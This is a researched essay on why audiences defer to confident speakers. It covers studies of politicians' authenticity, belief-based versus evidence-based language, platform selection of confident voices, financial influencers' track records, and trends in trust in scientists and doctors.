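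Later work by the same team makes loyalty look more important. In *When Truth Trumps Facts* (2024), Kim, Hahl and colleagues surveyed American voters about false statements by politicians, including Trump, Joe Biden and Ron DeSantis (University of Colorado Boulder, *Voters view facts as flexible when it comes to political misinformation*, 2025). Voters of both parties tended to support their own side's statements even after learning that they were false. These voters thought it mattered more that the politician had "sent the right message about American priorities" (The Society Pages, *Fact and Fiction in American Politics and When It Doesn't Matter*, 2024).

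One of the researchers writes in Civil Beat's *Why Voters Often Defend Political Misinformation* (2024) that voters cared more about "moral truth" when they liked the politician and more about strict accuracy when they didn't. Loyalty would produce this double standard. Grievance may still contribute, since people whose party holds the presidency can feel that courts, newspapers or universities are against them. The researchers also asked voters whether a statement was justified, not whether the speaker seemed authentic, so the surveys don't directly contradict the earlier theory.

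People may also call a speaker authentic because they agree with him. In *Perceived authenticity as a vicarious justification for prejudice*, White and Crandall (2022) asked 126 people how authentic the writers of various negative comments were. People who were more prejudiced against Muslims found anti-Muslim comments more authentic, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of prejudice. They did not find negative comments about politicians, pizza or the beach more authentic. In later studies, the link was stronger when people thought the prejudice was socially unacceptable.

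White and Crandall conclude that people call a statement authentic when they agree with it but feel unable to say it themselves. If so, calling a speaker authentic is partly a way of defending him, and isn't always a judgement of his character. This can't fully explain the student elections, because participants were randomly assigned to read about a grievance or not, so the groups should have started with similar prejudices. But in a real election, the voters who feel ignored by the establishment may also be the ones who agree with the candidate, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

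### When the public replies in the same style

Politicians' style also affects how people answer them. Carrella, Aroyehun, Lasser, Lewandowsky and colleagues analysed 97,510 replies to 10,164 tweets by members of Congress in *Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies* (2025). They used a measure of style from their 2023 paper.

The measure starts from two lists of 37 keywords. Words such as "feel", "guess" and "seem" indicate belief-speaking, while "determine", "evidence" and "examine" indicate fact-speaking. A program represents each word as a string of numbers, so that words people use in similar contexts have similar numbers. It averages the numbers for each list and for each tweet, and calculates how close the tweet is to each list. The researchers then put both results on a common scale and subtract:

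style score = closeness to fact-speaking − closeness to belief-speaking

If a tweet is one standard deviation above average for fact-speaking and half a standard deviation below average for belief-speaking, its score is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. A negative score means the tweet leans towards belief-speaking. The scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings, but they measure only wording, so "The evidence proves that they faked the moon landing" would probably count as fact-speaking although it is false.

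Replies tended to match the tweets. Democrats' most strongly belief-speaking tweets, for example, received 3,340 strongly belief-speaking replies and 1,889 strongly fact-speaking ones. But the overall link was weak. When a Democrat's tweet scored one standard deviation higher, the replies scored only about 0.075 points higher on average, and slightly less than that for Republicans.

A match like this doesn't prove that politicians influence how people reply. People who like belief-speaking may follow politicians who use it, and a tweet about the cost of a bill will attract replies about costs whatever its style. Carrella and colleagues adjusted for topic in their main analysis. They also found that, among 2,105 people who had replied to both styles from the same politician, replies changed with the politician's style. The match therefore can't come only from different people following different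 politicians, though people still chose which tweets to answer.

In an experiment that removed that choice, an AI model wrote belief-speaking and fact-speaking versions of fictional tweets about ten political issues, and the researchers randomly chose which version each of 394 Americans would answer. Replies averaged −0.18 after belief-speaking tweets and +0.18 after fact-speaking ones, so a tweet's style does affect the style of the replies.

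Carrella and colleagues call this "contagion", but it doesn't show that people adopted the politician's idea of honesty, because people often reuse each other's words in conversation. Someone who answers "I believe we must act" with "I believe you're a fraud" has matched the politician's style without trusting him. On Twitter, people used more belief-speaking when they replied to politicians of the opposing party. Lasser and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their data on tweets can't show whether the public thought the politicians were honest.

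### Backing a speaker without believing him

People can find a speaker genuine without believing what he says. Shortly after the 2016 election, Hahl and colleagues showed 402 Americans a tweet in which Trump said the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make US manufacturing uncompetitive. Of the 186 who had voted for him, 69% rated the statement highly false and only 5% rated it highly true, but 62% rated Trump highly authentic. Those who saw the tweet as a challenge to the elite tended to find him more authentic.

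The survey probably understates how many of Trump's voters had believed the tweet, because respondents learned that the statement was false before they gave their views. Even then, only 69% of his voters rated it as highly false, compared with 96% of Clinton's. But the Trump voters who accepted the correction and still found him authentic weren't basing that judgment on the claim being true.

Carrella and colleagues mention experiments in which correcting Trump's false claims weakened people's belief in them but didn't change how people felt about him or whether they planned to vote for him. As an exception, they cite the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, which many of his followers seem to have really believed. Their belief persisted when researchers used methods that usually separate real belief from going along with a claim.

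People may also tolerate a lie without thinking the liar honest. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (Huttunen and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,537 people in Britain and the United States. Participants took the perspective of either "Sam", who judges honesty by sincerity, or "Taylor", who judges it by accuracy. They then read about a fictional politician, Mr Smith, who always spoke his mind (for those taking Sam's perspective) or always stuck to verifiable facts (for those taking Taylor's). In some versions he also lied, for example by using made-up data.

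People who took Sam's perspective were more tolerant of dishonesty by politicians in all four experiments. But they never rated Mr Smith as more honest than people who took Taylor's perspective did, and in two experiments they rated him as less honest. In all four experiments, people rated him as less honest if he lied.

However, participants had agreed to answer as Sam or Taylor would. Their answers may reflect what they thought a person who values sincerity would tolerate rather than what they would tolerate themselves. Mr Smith's style also always matched the perspective they had taken, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a listener's idea of honesty from the effect of the politician's speaking style.

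A supporter who knows that one of a speaker's statements is false may still defer to him about other things. If she has decided that he is on her side, she may take his word about a trade agreement she has never read, and she would have no way of noticing a false claim about it.

### Experts who speak for an institution

An expert who speaks for an institution can have the opposite problem, because people may think she is competent but doubt that she means what she says. Suppose a health agency's spokeswoman reads out a statement on aspirin that a committee has approved. If she would read it out whether or not she agreed with it, listeners can't learn her own opinion from it. The statement may still be excellent evidence about aspirin, because several specialists have checked it.

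The research on this covers politicians and other public figures, so it supports the point about experts only indirectly. White and Crandall cite Cohen and Tyler (2016), who found that public figures seem less authentic when they hire someone to write their social media posts. They also cite Pillow and colleagues (2017), who found that candidates seem more authentic when they appear unfiltered, because people think these candidates are resisting outside influence. An institution's spokeswoman is by definition under outside influence, and the review of her words before she speaks is part of what makes them reliable.

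In the survey by Hahl and colleagues, only 30% of Hillary Clinton's voters rated her as highly authentic, about half the share of Trump's voters who said the same of him. Clinton's voters emphasised her competence instead.

Experts can offer evidence and still sound sincere. In the main analysis by Lasser and colleagues, Republicans who used more belief-speaking shared links to less reliable websites, but Democrats who used more of it showed no clear drop in source quality. So the pharmacist could tell the 66-year-old woman that she would give her own mother the same advice, and then explain what the trials found about bleeding. The first statement would show the woman that the pharmacist means what she says, as the neighbour's manner already does for him.

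## How online media select speakers

A neighbour can give a woman advice about aspirin because he lives next door, but a stranger's video about it reaches her only after competing with thousands of others for attention, with the help of likes, shares and the platform's recommendations. If that competition favours people who sound sure, the speakers she sees will be overconfident even if people in general aren't.

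### Picking the surest people from a large crowd

Suppose confidence and knowledge both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3. If we measure each in standard deviations from the average, the average knowledge of a group chosen for its confidence is 0.3 times its average confidence. The table shows what happens when only the most confident people get heard.

| Who gets heard | Average confidence | Average knowledge | Gap |
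|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The most confident 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 | 1.87 |
| The most confident 0.01% | 3.96 | 1.19 | 2.77 |

The gap in this example appears because the audience hears people chosen for their confidence, and their knowledge tends to be closer to average because of regression toward the mean. No individual has become more confident. If a platform promoted the most knowledgeable 1% instead, the figures would swap, and audiences might complain that public speakers were too timid.

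The gap between the most prominent speaker's confidence and knowledge also grows with the size of the crowd. The most confident person at a village meeting of 100 is roughly in the top 1% for confidence, while the most confident of 10,000 people online is roughly in the top 0.01%. Moving a debate online could therefore make its most prominent speaker more overconfident, even if no individual's confidence changes.

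The average member of the most confident 1% still knows more than about 79% of the population, although about one in five members knows less than the average person. If confidence and knowledge are even weakly positively correlated, selecting speakers for confidence alone can't bring their average knowledge below the population's. That would require another cause, such as selection for a quality that attracts an audience but is associated with knowing less.

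No real platform selects speakers this strictly. If reach correlates with confidence at 0.3, and knowledge affects reach only through confidence, the 1% of people with the most reach average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean in confidence and 0.24 in knowledge. The gap between the two is then 0.56, down from 1.87 under strict selection, so its size depends heavily on how strongly confidence attracts attention.

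### Whether certainty attracts attention

Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren (2021) found in *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media* that brands' posts on Facebook and Twitter tended to get more likes, comments and shares if they included words expressing certainty, such as "always" and "everything". In two experiments, such words made brands seem more powerful, which made people keener to engage with them.

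Most of the posts, though, were unlike medical advice. In *Expressing Certainty in Social Media Messages Engages Consumers*, Pezzuti's examples of successful posts, picked from more than 15,000 messages, include McDonald's "The complete package" and Nike's "Proof there's nothing to prove". One experiment compared "the absolute best in data storage" with "the best in data storage". Nobody can prove a slogan like Nike's wrong, and a brand that sounds powerful may appeal to people who would distrust a stranger for sounding the same way.

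In two studies of ordinary posts on X, those that expressed uncertainty got more engagement than others. *Linguistic Uncertainty and Engagement in Arabic-Language X (formerly Twitter) Discourse* (Soufan, 2026) found that, among 16,695 posts about Lebanon, those with signs of uncertainty, such as "perhaps" or "it is said", got about 25% more engagement after adjusting for length, links and whether the account was verified. *Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X* (Soufan, 2026) covered 2,258 English posts about inflation, the US Federal Reserve and American politics. The uncertain posts averaged 6.64 replies against 3.65 for the others, but got only 3% more likes. After adjustment, the difference in replies fell to about 13%.

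Doubt may not explain all of this. Soufan's method counts questions as uncertain, and people reply to questions in order to answer them. A native speaker checked 200 of the Arabic posts and found that fewer than half of those the software had labelled uncertain actually were. Neither study adjusted for follower counts, so accounts with large audiences may have used more of these words.

Which speakers a platform favours also depends on how it measures engagement. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) summarises research by Jonah Berger and colleagues on what keeps people reading, and warns that findings about one kind of engagement may not apply to another. Emotional language kept people reading partly by making them feel uncertain. A platform that promotes what people look at longest might therefore favour speakers who keep them in suspense,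 while one that counts likes might favour speakers who make flat assertions.

Simplicity may matter more than certainty in what people click on. *Reading dies in complexity* (2024) draws on 7,371 experiments in which the Washington Post tested competing headlines, and the simpler ones got more clicks. "Everyone over sixty should take aspirin" is simpler than a pharmacist's conditional answer. If people click on the simpler version, they will hear more unqualified claims even if they don't particularly like confident speakers.

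### Stock tips and followers

It is hard to tell whether online audiences choose well-informed speakers, because few topics supply a quick and public test of who was right. The stock market does. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, used 72 million posts from StockTwits, a site where investors discuss shares, to measure the skill of 29,475 financial influencers. (They counted anyone who posted regularly, so most of these influencers had small audiences. The median was ten followers.)

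Software rated each post as positive, negative or neutral about a share. Kakhbod and colleagues combined each user's posts about a share on a given day into a single tip, ignored neutral ones, and scored the rest as follows:

score = direction of the tip (+1 or −1) × abnormal return over the next 20 trading days

The abnormal return is how much better or worse the share did than its usual relationship with the wider market would predict. If a user praises a share that then does 3 percentage points worse than expected, the tip scores −3. If she criticises one that does 2 points worse than expected, it scores +2. Her average over these two tips is −0.5.

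Luck strongly affects such averages. The typical user's score had a margin of error several times larger than the score itself. But luck alone would give about 5% of users a score statistically distinguishable from zero, and 19.5% had one. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore estimated which mixture of skilled, unskilled and "antiskilled" users, with luck added, would best reproduce the observed scores.

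| Type of user | Share of users | Average true skill, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Very skilled | 5.1% | +8.14 |
| Somewhat skilled | 23.5% | +1.49 |
| Unskilled | 16.6% | 0 |
| Somewhat antiskilled | 45.5% | −1.19 |
| Very antiskilled | 9.3% | −9.15 |

About 55% of users thus did worse than chance, most by a small amount. Kakhbod and colleagues reported a similar figure, 56%, in the first version of the paper in 2023. The method is much better at estimating how many users are skilled than at identifying them. Fewer than 3% of users were unambiguously skilled, so a follower would have a hard time finding one.

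Users with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled. The selection calculation doesn't fully explain this, because in it the people who get heard still know more than average. Posting frequency is probably another cause. Users who posted 1% more had about 0.7% more followers, and frequent posters were less likely to be skilled. Antiskilled users also tended to recommend shares that had already risen, whereas skilled users more often went against recent price movements and the prevailing mood.

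A large following might itself make an influencer's tips look worse. If thousands of people buy a share on the day an influencer praises it, they push up its price, and the influencer gets a bad score when the price falls back over the next month. The tip would still have been bad for a follower who bought late, but the score wouldn't show that the influencer knew less.

The study also did not measure how confident users sounded or felt. Kakhbod and colleagues list overconfidence as one possible reason for bad tips, alongside biased beliefs, the wish for attention and conflicts of interest. An influencer who praises a share he privately plans to sell, for example, may be misleading followers on purpose. The finding is therefore strong evidence that wide reach can accompany bad advice, but only indirect evidence that confidence explains the link.

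Results differ on other sites. UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?* describes Dominik Papies and Jan Jacobsen's study of about 46,000 videos from 231 YouTube channels. Investors who followed a typical channel's recommendations and held each one for a year would have trailed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 43 percentage points. But a channel's subscriber count didn't predict how well its recommendations did. The study left out channels with fewer than 10,000 subscribers, so it doesn't show whether popular channels are worse than obscure ones.

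On a Nordic trading site, followers did slightly favour the better performers. Hull and Qi, in *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, studied 5.7 million trades by about 32,000 users of the site, which makes all trades public and rates each investor's past performance from 0 to 3. Among investors who had joined at the same time, those with the top rating had 26% more followers than those with the lowest. Showing people a track record may therefore help them choose, although the sites differ in other ways too. Any help is limited, since the 100 most-followed investors had an average rating of 0.94, and a rating of 1 requires only a positive return.

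### Famous experts before social media

This kind of selection predates the internet. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Explaining everything with one big idea makes for a better interview, but experts who did so forecast worse than those who drew on many ideas.

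Tetlock's famous experts resemble the speakers in the selection calculation more than StockTwits users do. They knew far more about politics than the average viewer, but they were surer than their knowledge justified. We can't be certain that the media picked them for their overconfidence, since people who appear on television every week may become bolder because interviewers keep asking them for clear predictions.

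### How creators check what they post

Speakers who pass on other people's claims can spread mistakes without being especially sure of themselves. For UNESCO's *Behind the Screens* (2024), researchers surveyed 500 people in 45 countries and territories who regularly post online and have at least 1,000 followers. UN Geneva (2024) announced that 62% of them "lack basic fact-checking practices". The detailed answers are less dramatic:

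| What creators do before sharing something | Share |
|---|---|
| Check the facts | 36.9% |
| Share it if they trust the source or creator | 33.5% |
| Share it without checking if it is entertaining or useful | 15.8% |
| Check news, but nothing else | 13.2% |
| Something else | 0.6% |

The 62% figure includes creators who check news, so about half of the creators check at least news. It also includes creators who rely on a source they trust, which is often as sensible as the woman relying on her pharmacist.

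When judging whether an online source is credible, 42% of creators look mainly at its likes and views, while only 17% look mainly at the evidence it gives. If many creators rely on likes, a claim that gets an early burst of them will seem more credible to the next creator, who will pass it on and bring it more likes. The likes are then poor evidence that anyone has checked the claim, because earlier likes helped produce them.

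The survey can't show that platforms favour careless people, because it didn't compare these creators with people who have no audience, or successful creators with unsuccessful ones. Most respondents had fewer than 10,000 followers. Many post about subjects such as fashion and music, where there may be few facts to check, and 58% draw on their own experience.

Incomplete health information can do harm even when every statement in it is true. In *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (2025), Brooke Nickel and colleagues examined 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about tests that can lead healthy people into treatment they don't need. They found that 87% mentioned benefits and only 15% mentioned harms. Doctors' posts were more likely than other people's to mention harms. These figures don't show that platforms give one-sided posts a larger audience, but a doctor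 who covers benefits and harms has more to fit into a short video than someone who covers only benefits.

### Why mistakes cost an online speaker little

In laboratory studies, confident speakers often lost credibility when listeners learned they had been wrong. Online, the people who hear a speaker's next claim may never have heard the last one. Suppose 40% of the people who see a speaker's latest post also saw the previous one, and one in ten of those has learned that the previous one was wrong. Then only 4% of the audience knows about the mistake. If sounding certain attracts 10% more viewers, the speaker gains viewers overall even if that entire 4% leaves.

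Corrections have the same difficulty reaching people. Ushe Chamboko, a South African creator who posts about current affairs, told UNESCO's researchers that when he posts something false, he leaves it up, marks it as fake and tells his followers. But people who saw a copy of the original on another account may not see the correction.

Many claims also take so long to test that the audience has moved on before the result is known. An election forecast may be testable within weeks, but testing advice about preventing heart attacks takes years and thousands of patients. Even when claims can be tested quickly, skilled speakers may not outlast the others. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* reports that skilled users on StockTwits, where a month was enough to test a tip, were no more likely than the others to remain active in the long run, even though one would expect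 bad tips to drive followers towards the skilled minority.

Kakhbod and colleagues model how this could happen. In their model, an influencer's visibility depends on how many followers he has and how much effort he puts into engaging them. A bigger audience makes more effort worthwhile, so visibility rises with the square of the number of followers. If two influencers gain equally from each follower and find posting equally hard, one with 2,000 followers will be four times as visible as one with 1,000. Newcomers who care mostly about visibility will then choose the more popular one about four times out of five, which widens his lead.

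The better adviser would have pulled ahead in the same way if she had started with 2,000 followers, because the loop itself doesn't favour bad advice. The worse adviser wins only if he starts with a lead or gains more from engaging his audience than she does, perhaps because he doesn't spend his time on research. The model is better at explaining how an advantage lasts than why bad advisers get one.

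On a big platform, some speakers will also build impressive track records by luck. If 10,000 people each guess whether the market will rise or fall in ten successive months, with an even chance of being right each time, about ten of them will get every month right (10,000 ÷ 2¹⁰). These ten can truthfully advertise a perfect record, and nobody has much reason to look up the other 9,990. A viewer who checks an influencer's track record, as Goldman recommends, may therefore find a perfect record that is due to luck.

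### Following without deferring

People may follow someone because he is funny or because he says what they already think. If so, his reach is a poor measure of how many people defer to him. A viewer may laugh at a stock tip without moving her savings, and an influencer whose followers all agreed with him already may not have changed their opinions.

Agreement and similarity affect whom people follow. On the Nordic site, investors were 6.3 percentage points more likely to follow someone from their own country, and a shared language added 2.1 points. Followers may also hold the same shares as an influencer because they chose someone with similar tastes.

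Hull and Qi could separate influence from taste because the site automatically signed up new users as followers of certain investors and changed those investors from time to time, so which ones a newcomer got was close to random. Following an investor through this automatic sign-up raised the overlap between the two people's holdings by 3.8 percentage points, more than the initial average overlap. The overlap in sales rose by 4.6 points and in purchases by only 0.3. On average, followers traded a day after the investor they followed.

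So on this site at least, reach changed what people did with their money. It is less certain that they were deferring, because some may have noticed that somebody had sold a share and then looked into it for themselves. Followers took up index funds from the investors they followed, but not risky products that use borrowed money to magnify gains and losses.

The influence seems to last, since 71% of the links between followers and investors in 2023 remained in 2025. Someone who began following an investor for entertainment, or because the site had signed her up, would by default have kept getting an email each time he bought or sold.

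## Whether such deference has risen

Deference to confident but less-informed speakers has risen if listeners now choose a confident speaker who knows less over a cautious expert more often than comparable listeners did in the past when given the same choice.

More people can end up following bad advice even if listeners are no more inclined to defer to confident speakers. If 10% of adults hear a confident speaker disagree with a better-informed but less confident one in a given month, and 30% of those listeners follow the confident speaker, then 3% of adults follow the worse advice. If a new app raises the 10% to 40% and listeners choose as before, 12% of adults will follow it. People who complain that audiences have become worse at judging speakers may only have noticed that confident amateurs are easier to come across.

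Nobody seems to have repeated the same experiment on similar people every few years, which would be the most direct way to look for a rise in deference. The closest comparison is the car-accident case, which Tenney and colleagues used in 2007 and Pozzi and Mazzarella used again in 2023. But the later study changed the story and the questions, so either change could explain a difference in the results.

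Repeating Pozzi and Mazzarella's study properly would not be expensive. In the version with the twin, 63% of participants at first believed the confident witness over the cautious one. About 340 people in each round would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 63% to 73%. Detecting a rise to 68% would take about 1,400 in each.

Researchers haven't measured a rise in overconfidence either. Ian Anson, a political scientist at UMBC who studied how Americans overrate their political knowledge, writes in an article published by the university that his research can't determine whether the problem is growing, though he says it makes intuitive sense that it would be.

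The complaint is not new. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that "ignorance more frequently begets confidence than does knowledge". In a 1933 essay about the Nazis' rise to power, Bertrand Russell blamed the fact that "the stupid are cocksure while the intelligent are full of doubt". He thought this was a recent development, saying that intelligent reformers a hundred years earlier had been just as sure of themselves. Neither remark disproves a rise, but since Russell already thought the problem was new in 1933, the same impression today is weak evidence that it is.

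The remaining evidence is indirect and covers how politicians talk, how people rate their own knowledge, whom they say they trust and where they get their news.

### How politicians talk

The longest of these records covers speeches in the US Congress. In *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025) scored about 8.4 million speeches from 1879 to 2022, excluding short or purely procedural ones. They used much the same method as the research on politicians' tweets, with new lists of 49 words for evidence (such as "data", "proof" and "statistics") and 35 for intuition (such as "believe", "gut" and "common sense"). A higher score again means more evidence-based language.

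The average score was fairly stable until the 1940s, apart from dips around 1900 and during the Great Depression. It then rose to a peak of 0.36 in the 1975–76 session. Since then it has fallen by about 0.03 per two-year session, and in 2021–22 it was the lowest on record. Both parties' scores followed this pattern, though the Republicans' dropped more steeply in the last session, to a median of −0.75, compared with −0.44 for the Democrats.

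Social media can't have started this decline. A straight line fits it closely, and on that line about three fifths of the fall since 1975–76 had happened by the 2003–04 session, when Facebook launched. Television is a more plausible cause. The channel C-SPAN began live coverage of the House in 1979 and of the Senate in 1986, and Aroyehun and colleagues suggest that members may have begun to perform for the cameras. They also mention that party leaders influence who gets to speak, and that members in a polarised Congress may be more anxious to please their own side. Their data are correlational, so they present all of these as possible explanations.

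The decline doesn't come from Congress moving to subjects that involve less data, since it looks much the same when every topic counts equally. Nor does it seem to come from words changing their meaning. To check the scores themselves, Aroyehun and colleagues had 156 people rate 592 passages. Given one passage that raters considered evidence-based and one that they considered intuitive, the score puts the two in the right order 79% of the time. It does so 94% of the time for the decade beginning in 1989 but only 74% for 2019 to 2022, so it may be less reliable for the years in which it is lowest. (There were only 32 passages from those last years, which makes the 74% itself rather uncertain.)

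A bigger problem is that the score doesn't measure confidence. The intuition list includes "guess", "doubt", "opinion" and "suggest", which cautious speakers use. A senator who says "my guess is that this will cost more than we think" will score as more intuitive than one who says "the fact is that this will cost nothing". A Congress whose members hedged every sentence could therefore score worse than one whose members were certain and wrong.

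About half of the words on the intuition list concern falsehood or distrust, such as "lie", "phony", "propaganda" and "fake news". Members who accuse each other of lying more often will therefore lower the score, even if they cite as much evidence as before. The decline is still worrying, but growing hostility may explain part of it, since the score tends to be lower when the parties vote further apart (a correlation of −0.62).

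Tweets by members of Congress show a similar trend over a much shorter period. Lasser and colleagues found that belief-speaking in these tweets became more prominent and more distinct from fact-speaking between 2011 and 2022. Twitter was already popular in 2011, so the study has no earlier period for comparison. The decline seen in congressional speeches had also begun more than thirty years before then, so the change in tweets may be a late part of the same shift rather than an effect of Twitter.

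Jordan, Sterling and colleagues (2019) tried to measure confidence in speech in *Examining long-term trends in politics and culture through language of political leaders and cultural institutions*. They found that political leaders' language had become less analytic and more confident over many decades, with the largest and steadiest change among American presidents. Donald Trump scored lower on analytic language and higher on confidence than almost any president before him, but he roughly continued a trend that had begun long before he entered politics.

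Jordan and colleagues' measure of confidence, however, reflects social standing more than certainty. It depends heavily on pronouns, because people of high status tend to say "we" and "you" more and "I" less. "We will rebuild this country" scores as confident, but "I am absolutely sure that I am right" may not. The shift could have occurred because presidents began addressing the public directly on radio and television, where "we" and "you" come naturally, rather than because they became surer of their facts.

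Neither kind of record includes listeners' reactions. Politicians presumably avoid a style that loses them elections, so the spread of this style is some evidence that voters tolerate it. But voters may tolerate it because they share the speaker's party, and they may have tolerated it just as much in 1950, when fewer politicians tried it.

### How people rate their own knowledge

The best record of self-assessment over time covers a much shorter period. Hall and Smith had data on 1,985 students from eleven successive semesters of an introductory politics course, from autumn 2018 to autumn 2023. In the first week, students took a 42-question test on American government and rated their knowledge of American politics from 0 (none) to 10 (enough to run a presidential campaign). They could do these in either order.

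Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, reports that students averaged about 60% on the test and gave themselves modest ratings. About a third took the test before rating themselves, which Hall and Smith expected to humble them. It made no detectable difference, apparently because the students already didn't think they knew much. Average overconfidence was close to zero in every semester, and neither the pandemic nor the 2020 election changed it noticeably.

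The average gap of zero does not show whether the students overrated themselves. Hall and Smith divided students into fifths by test score and into fifths by self-rating, then subtracted one position from the other. If each fifth holds the same number of people, the average position is 3 on both lists, so the average gap must be zero. Their second measure, which expressed both results as distances from the average, must also average zero. A class in which everyone rated themselves 9 or 10 and scored 20% would still come out at about zero.

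These measures could have detected a change only if Hall and Smith ranked all 1,985 students together. Later students who thought they knew more would then have ranked higher than earlier ones. If each semester was ranked separately, even a large rise would have disappeared. The unranked results don't have this weakness, and they also barely changed. Students in 2023 knew about as much as students in 2018 and thought they knew about as much.

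That is useful evidence against a rapid rise among these students, but it is little help in judging the longer period that people have in mind. By 2018, most students had grown up with social media, and a rise between 2005 and 2018 would have happened before the first survey. First-year politics students may also judge themselves unusually carefully in the week when a professor begins to grade them.

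Hall and Smith think the wording of their question explains why they found so little overconfidence when other researchers have found a lot. Most studies ask people how well they did on a test they have just taken, and people tend to assume they beat the average. Hall and Smith asked about politics in general, which may remind people of everything they don't know. The top of their scale was also very demanding, since few people of any age feel able to run a presidential campaign, so a student who badly overrates herself on a quiz might still choose 4 out of 10.

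This makes it risky to infer a trend from separate studies. If researchers had asked about general knowledge in the 1990s and test scores in the 2020s, overconfidence would seem to have risen sharply even if people hadn't changed. Hall and Smith at least asked the same question throughout.

### Trust in scientists

Surveys of trust go back further and cover the whole adult population. Pollsters usually ask how much "confidence" people have in a group, meaning how much they trust it, not how sure anyone sounds. The table gives the percentage of US adults who had at least a fair amount of confidence in each group to act in the public's best interests, calculated by adding together the relevant answers in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026).

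| | 2016 | April 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 84 | 89 | 78 | 79 |
| Scientists | 76 | 87 | 73 | 77 |
| Religious leaders | 52 | 63 | 54 | 56 |
| Journalists (in 2016, "the news media") | 38 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Business leaders | 41 | 48 | 35 | 36 |
| Elected officials | 27 | 36 | 25 | 28 |

In this series, trust in scientists has fallen by ten points since April 2020, but it is no lower than in 2016, and the share of people with "a great deal" of confidence in them has risen from 21% to 28% since then. April 2020 is an unusual baseline because the pandemic had just begun, and every group in the table was more trusted then than on any of the other three dates. Medical scientists, though, are trusted somewhat less than in 2016 on this measure.

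Since 2020, trust in elected officials and religious leaders has fallen by about as much as trust in scientists, and trust in business leaders has fallen by slightly more. The survey therefore provides no evidence that people moved their trust from scientists to any of these groups. It doesn't cover neighbours, podcasters or people who make health videos, so it can't rule out a shift towards them.

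Small changes in these figures also deserve some suspicion. In late 2018, Pew asked about both "journalists" and "the news media", and 56% trusted the journalists while 48% trusted the media. That eight-point difference between labels is almost as large as the fall in trust in scientists between 2020 and 2025. Pew's question is also about motives. Someone who thinks scientists know their subject but serve their funders might answer "not too much", and that answer wouldn't show whether she would believe a confident amateur over them.

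The averages hide a large difference between the parties. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report that Republicans' confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021, and was 65% in October 2025. Among Democrats it was 91% in April 2020 and 90% in 2025. The Republican fall took place within twenty months and then stopped. A dispute over lockdowns, masks and vaccines would produce that pattern, but a slow change in how people respond to confident speakers would not.

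The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since 1973, shows a similar break. Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, writes that the share with at least some confidence has stayed above 80% for fifty years, but the share with a great deal dropped sharply in 2022. According to the AP-NORC Center's *Major declines in the public’s confidence in science*, it fell to 39%, from 48% in both 2018 and 2021. Among Republicans it fell by 23 points between 2018 and 2022, while among Democrats it rose early in the pandemic and then returned to its earlier level. (The 2021 survey used different methods because of the pandemic, so 2018 is the safer comparison.)

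The political divide is older than the pandemic. An earlier analysis of survey data found that conservatives lost confidence in science between the 1970s and 2010, while liberals and moderates did not. *The widening political divide over science* extends that analysis with data from the same survey up to 2024, and finds that confidence has also fallen among Republicans and regular churchgoers, and now among moderates.

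Part of this divide may have opened without anyone changing their mind about scientists. The political scientist James Druckman told Pearson that religious people, who have long trusted science less, have moved towards the Republicans, while graduates, who trust it more, have moved towards the Democrats. For example, two parties might each have 100 people, of whom 60 trust scientists and 40 don't. If 20 trusting people move from the first party to the second, and 20 distrustful people move the other way, trust will fall to 40% in the first party and rise to 80% in the second, while the national average stays at 60%.

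This sorting takes years, however, so it can't account for most of a 22-point drop in twenty months. It also can't explain why the national figure fell. Some Republicans must have lost trust in scientists during the pandemic. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication, argues that people often object to the policies that follow from science rather than the science itself. A shop owner who blames scientists for closing his shop may trust them less without believing anybody else more.

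There are fewer comparisons over time outside the United States. Cologna, Mede and colleagues surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023 and found an average trust score of 3.6 out of 5. The United States ranked in the top third of countries and China near the middle. This is good evidence that trust has not collapsed to a very low level worldwide, but they ran the survey only once, so it can't show whether trust was higher before. Pearson also cites a British survey in which the share of people who trust science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in the latest results, though 84% still had at least some trust. As in America, the comparison starts in the first year of the pandemic.

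### Doctors and health agencies

The 66-year-old woman wondering about aspirin has to choose between her neighbour and her own pharmacist, rather than "scientists" in general. The closest survey question is about people's own doctors and other healthcare providers, and trust in them seems to have held up. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) describes Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys carried out between April 2021 and August 2026. Confidence in people's own providers remained high throughout, while confidence in three federal health agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), declined significantly in 2025.

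Confidence in medicine has followed a trend more like that of confidence in science. In the General Social Survey, confidence in medicine fell by 14 points among Republicans between 2018 and 2022. People can evidently think less of medicine as an institution and still trust the clinicians who treat them, much as voters often dislike Congress but re-elect their own member.

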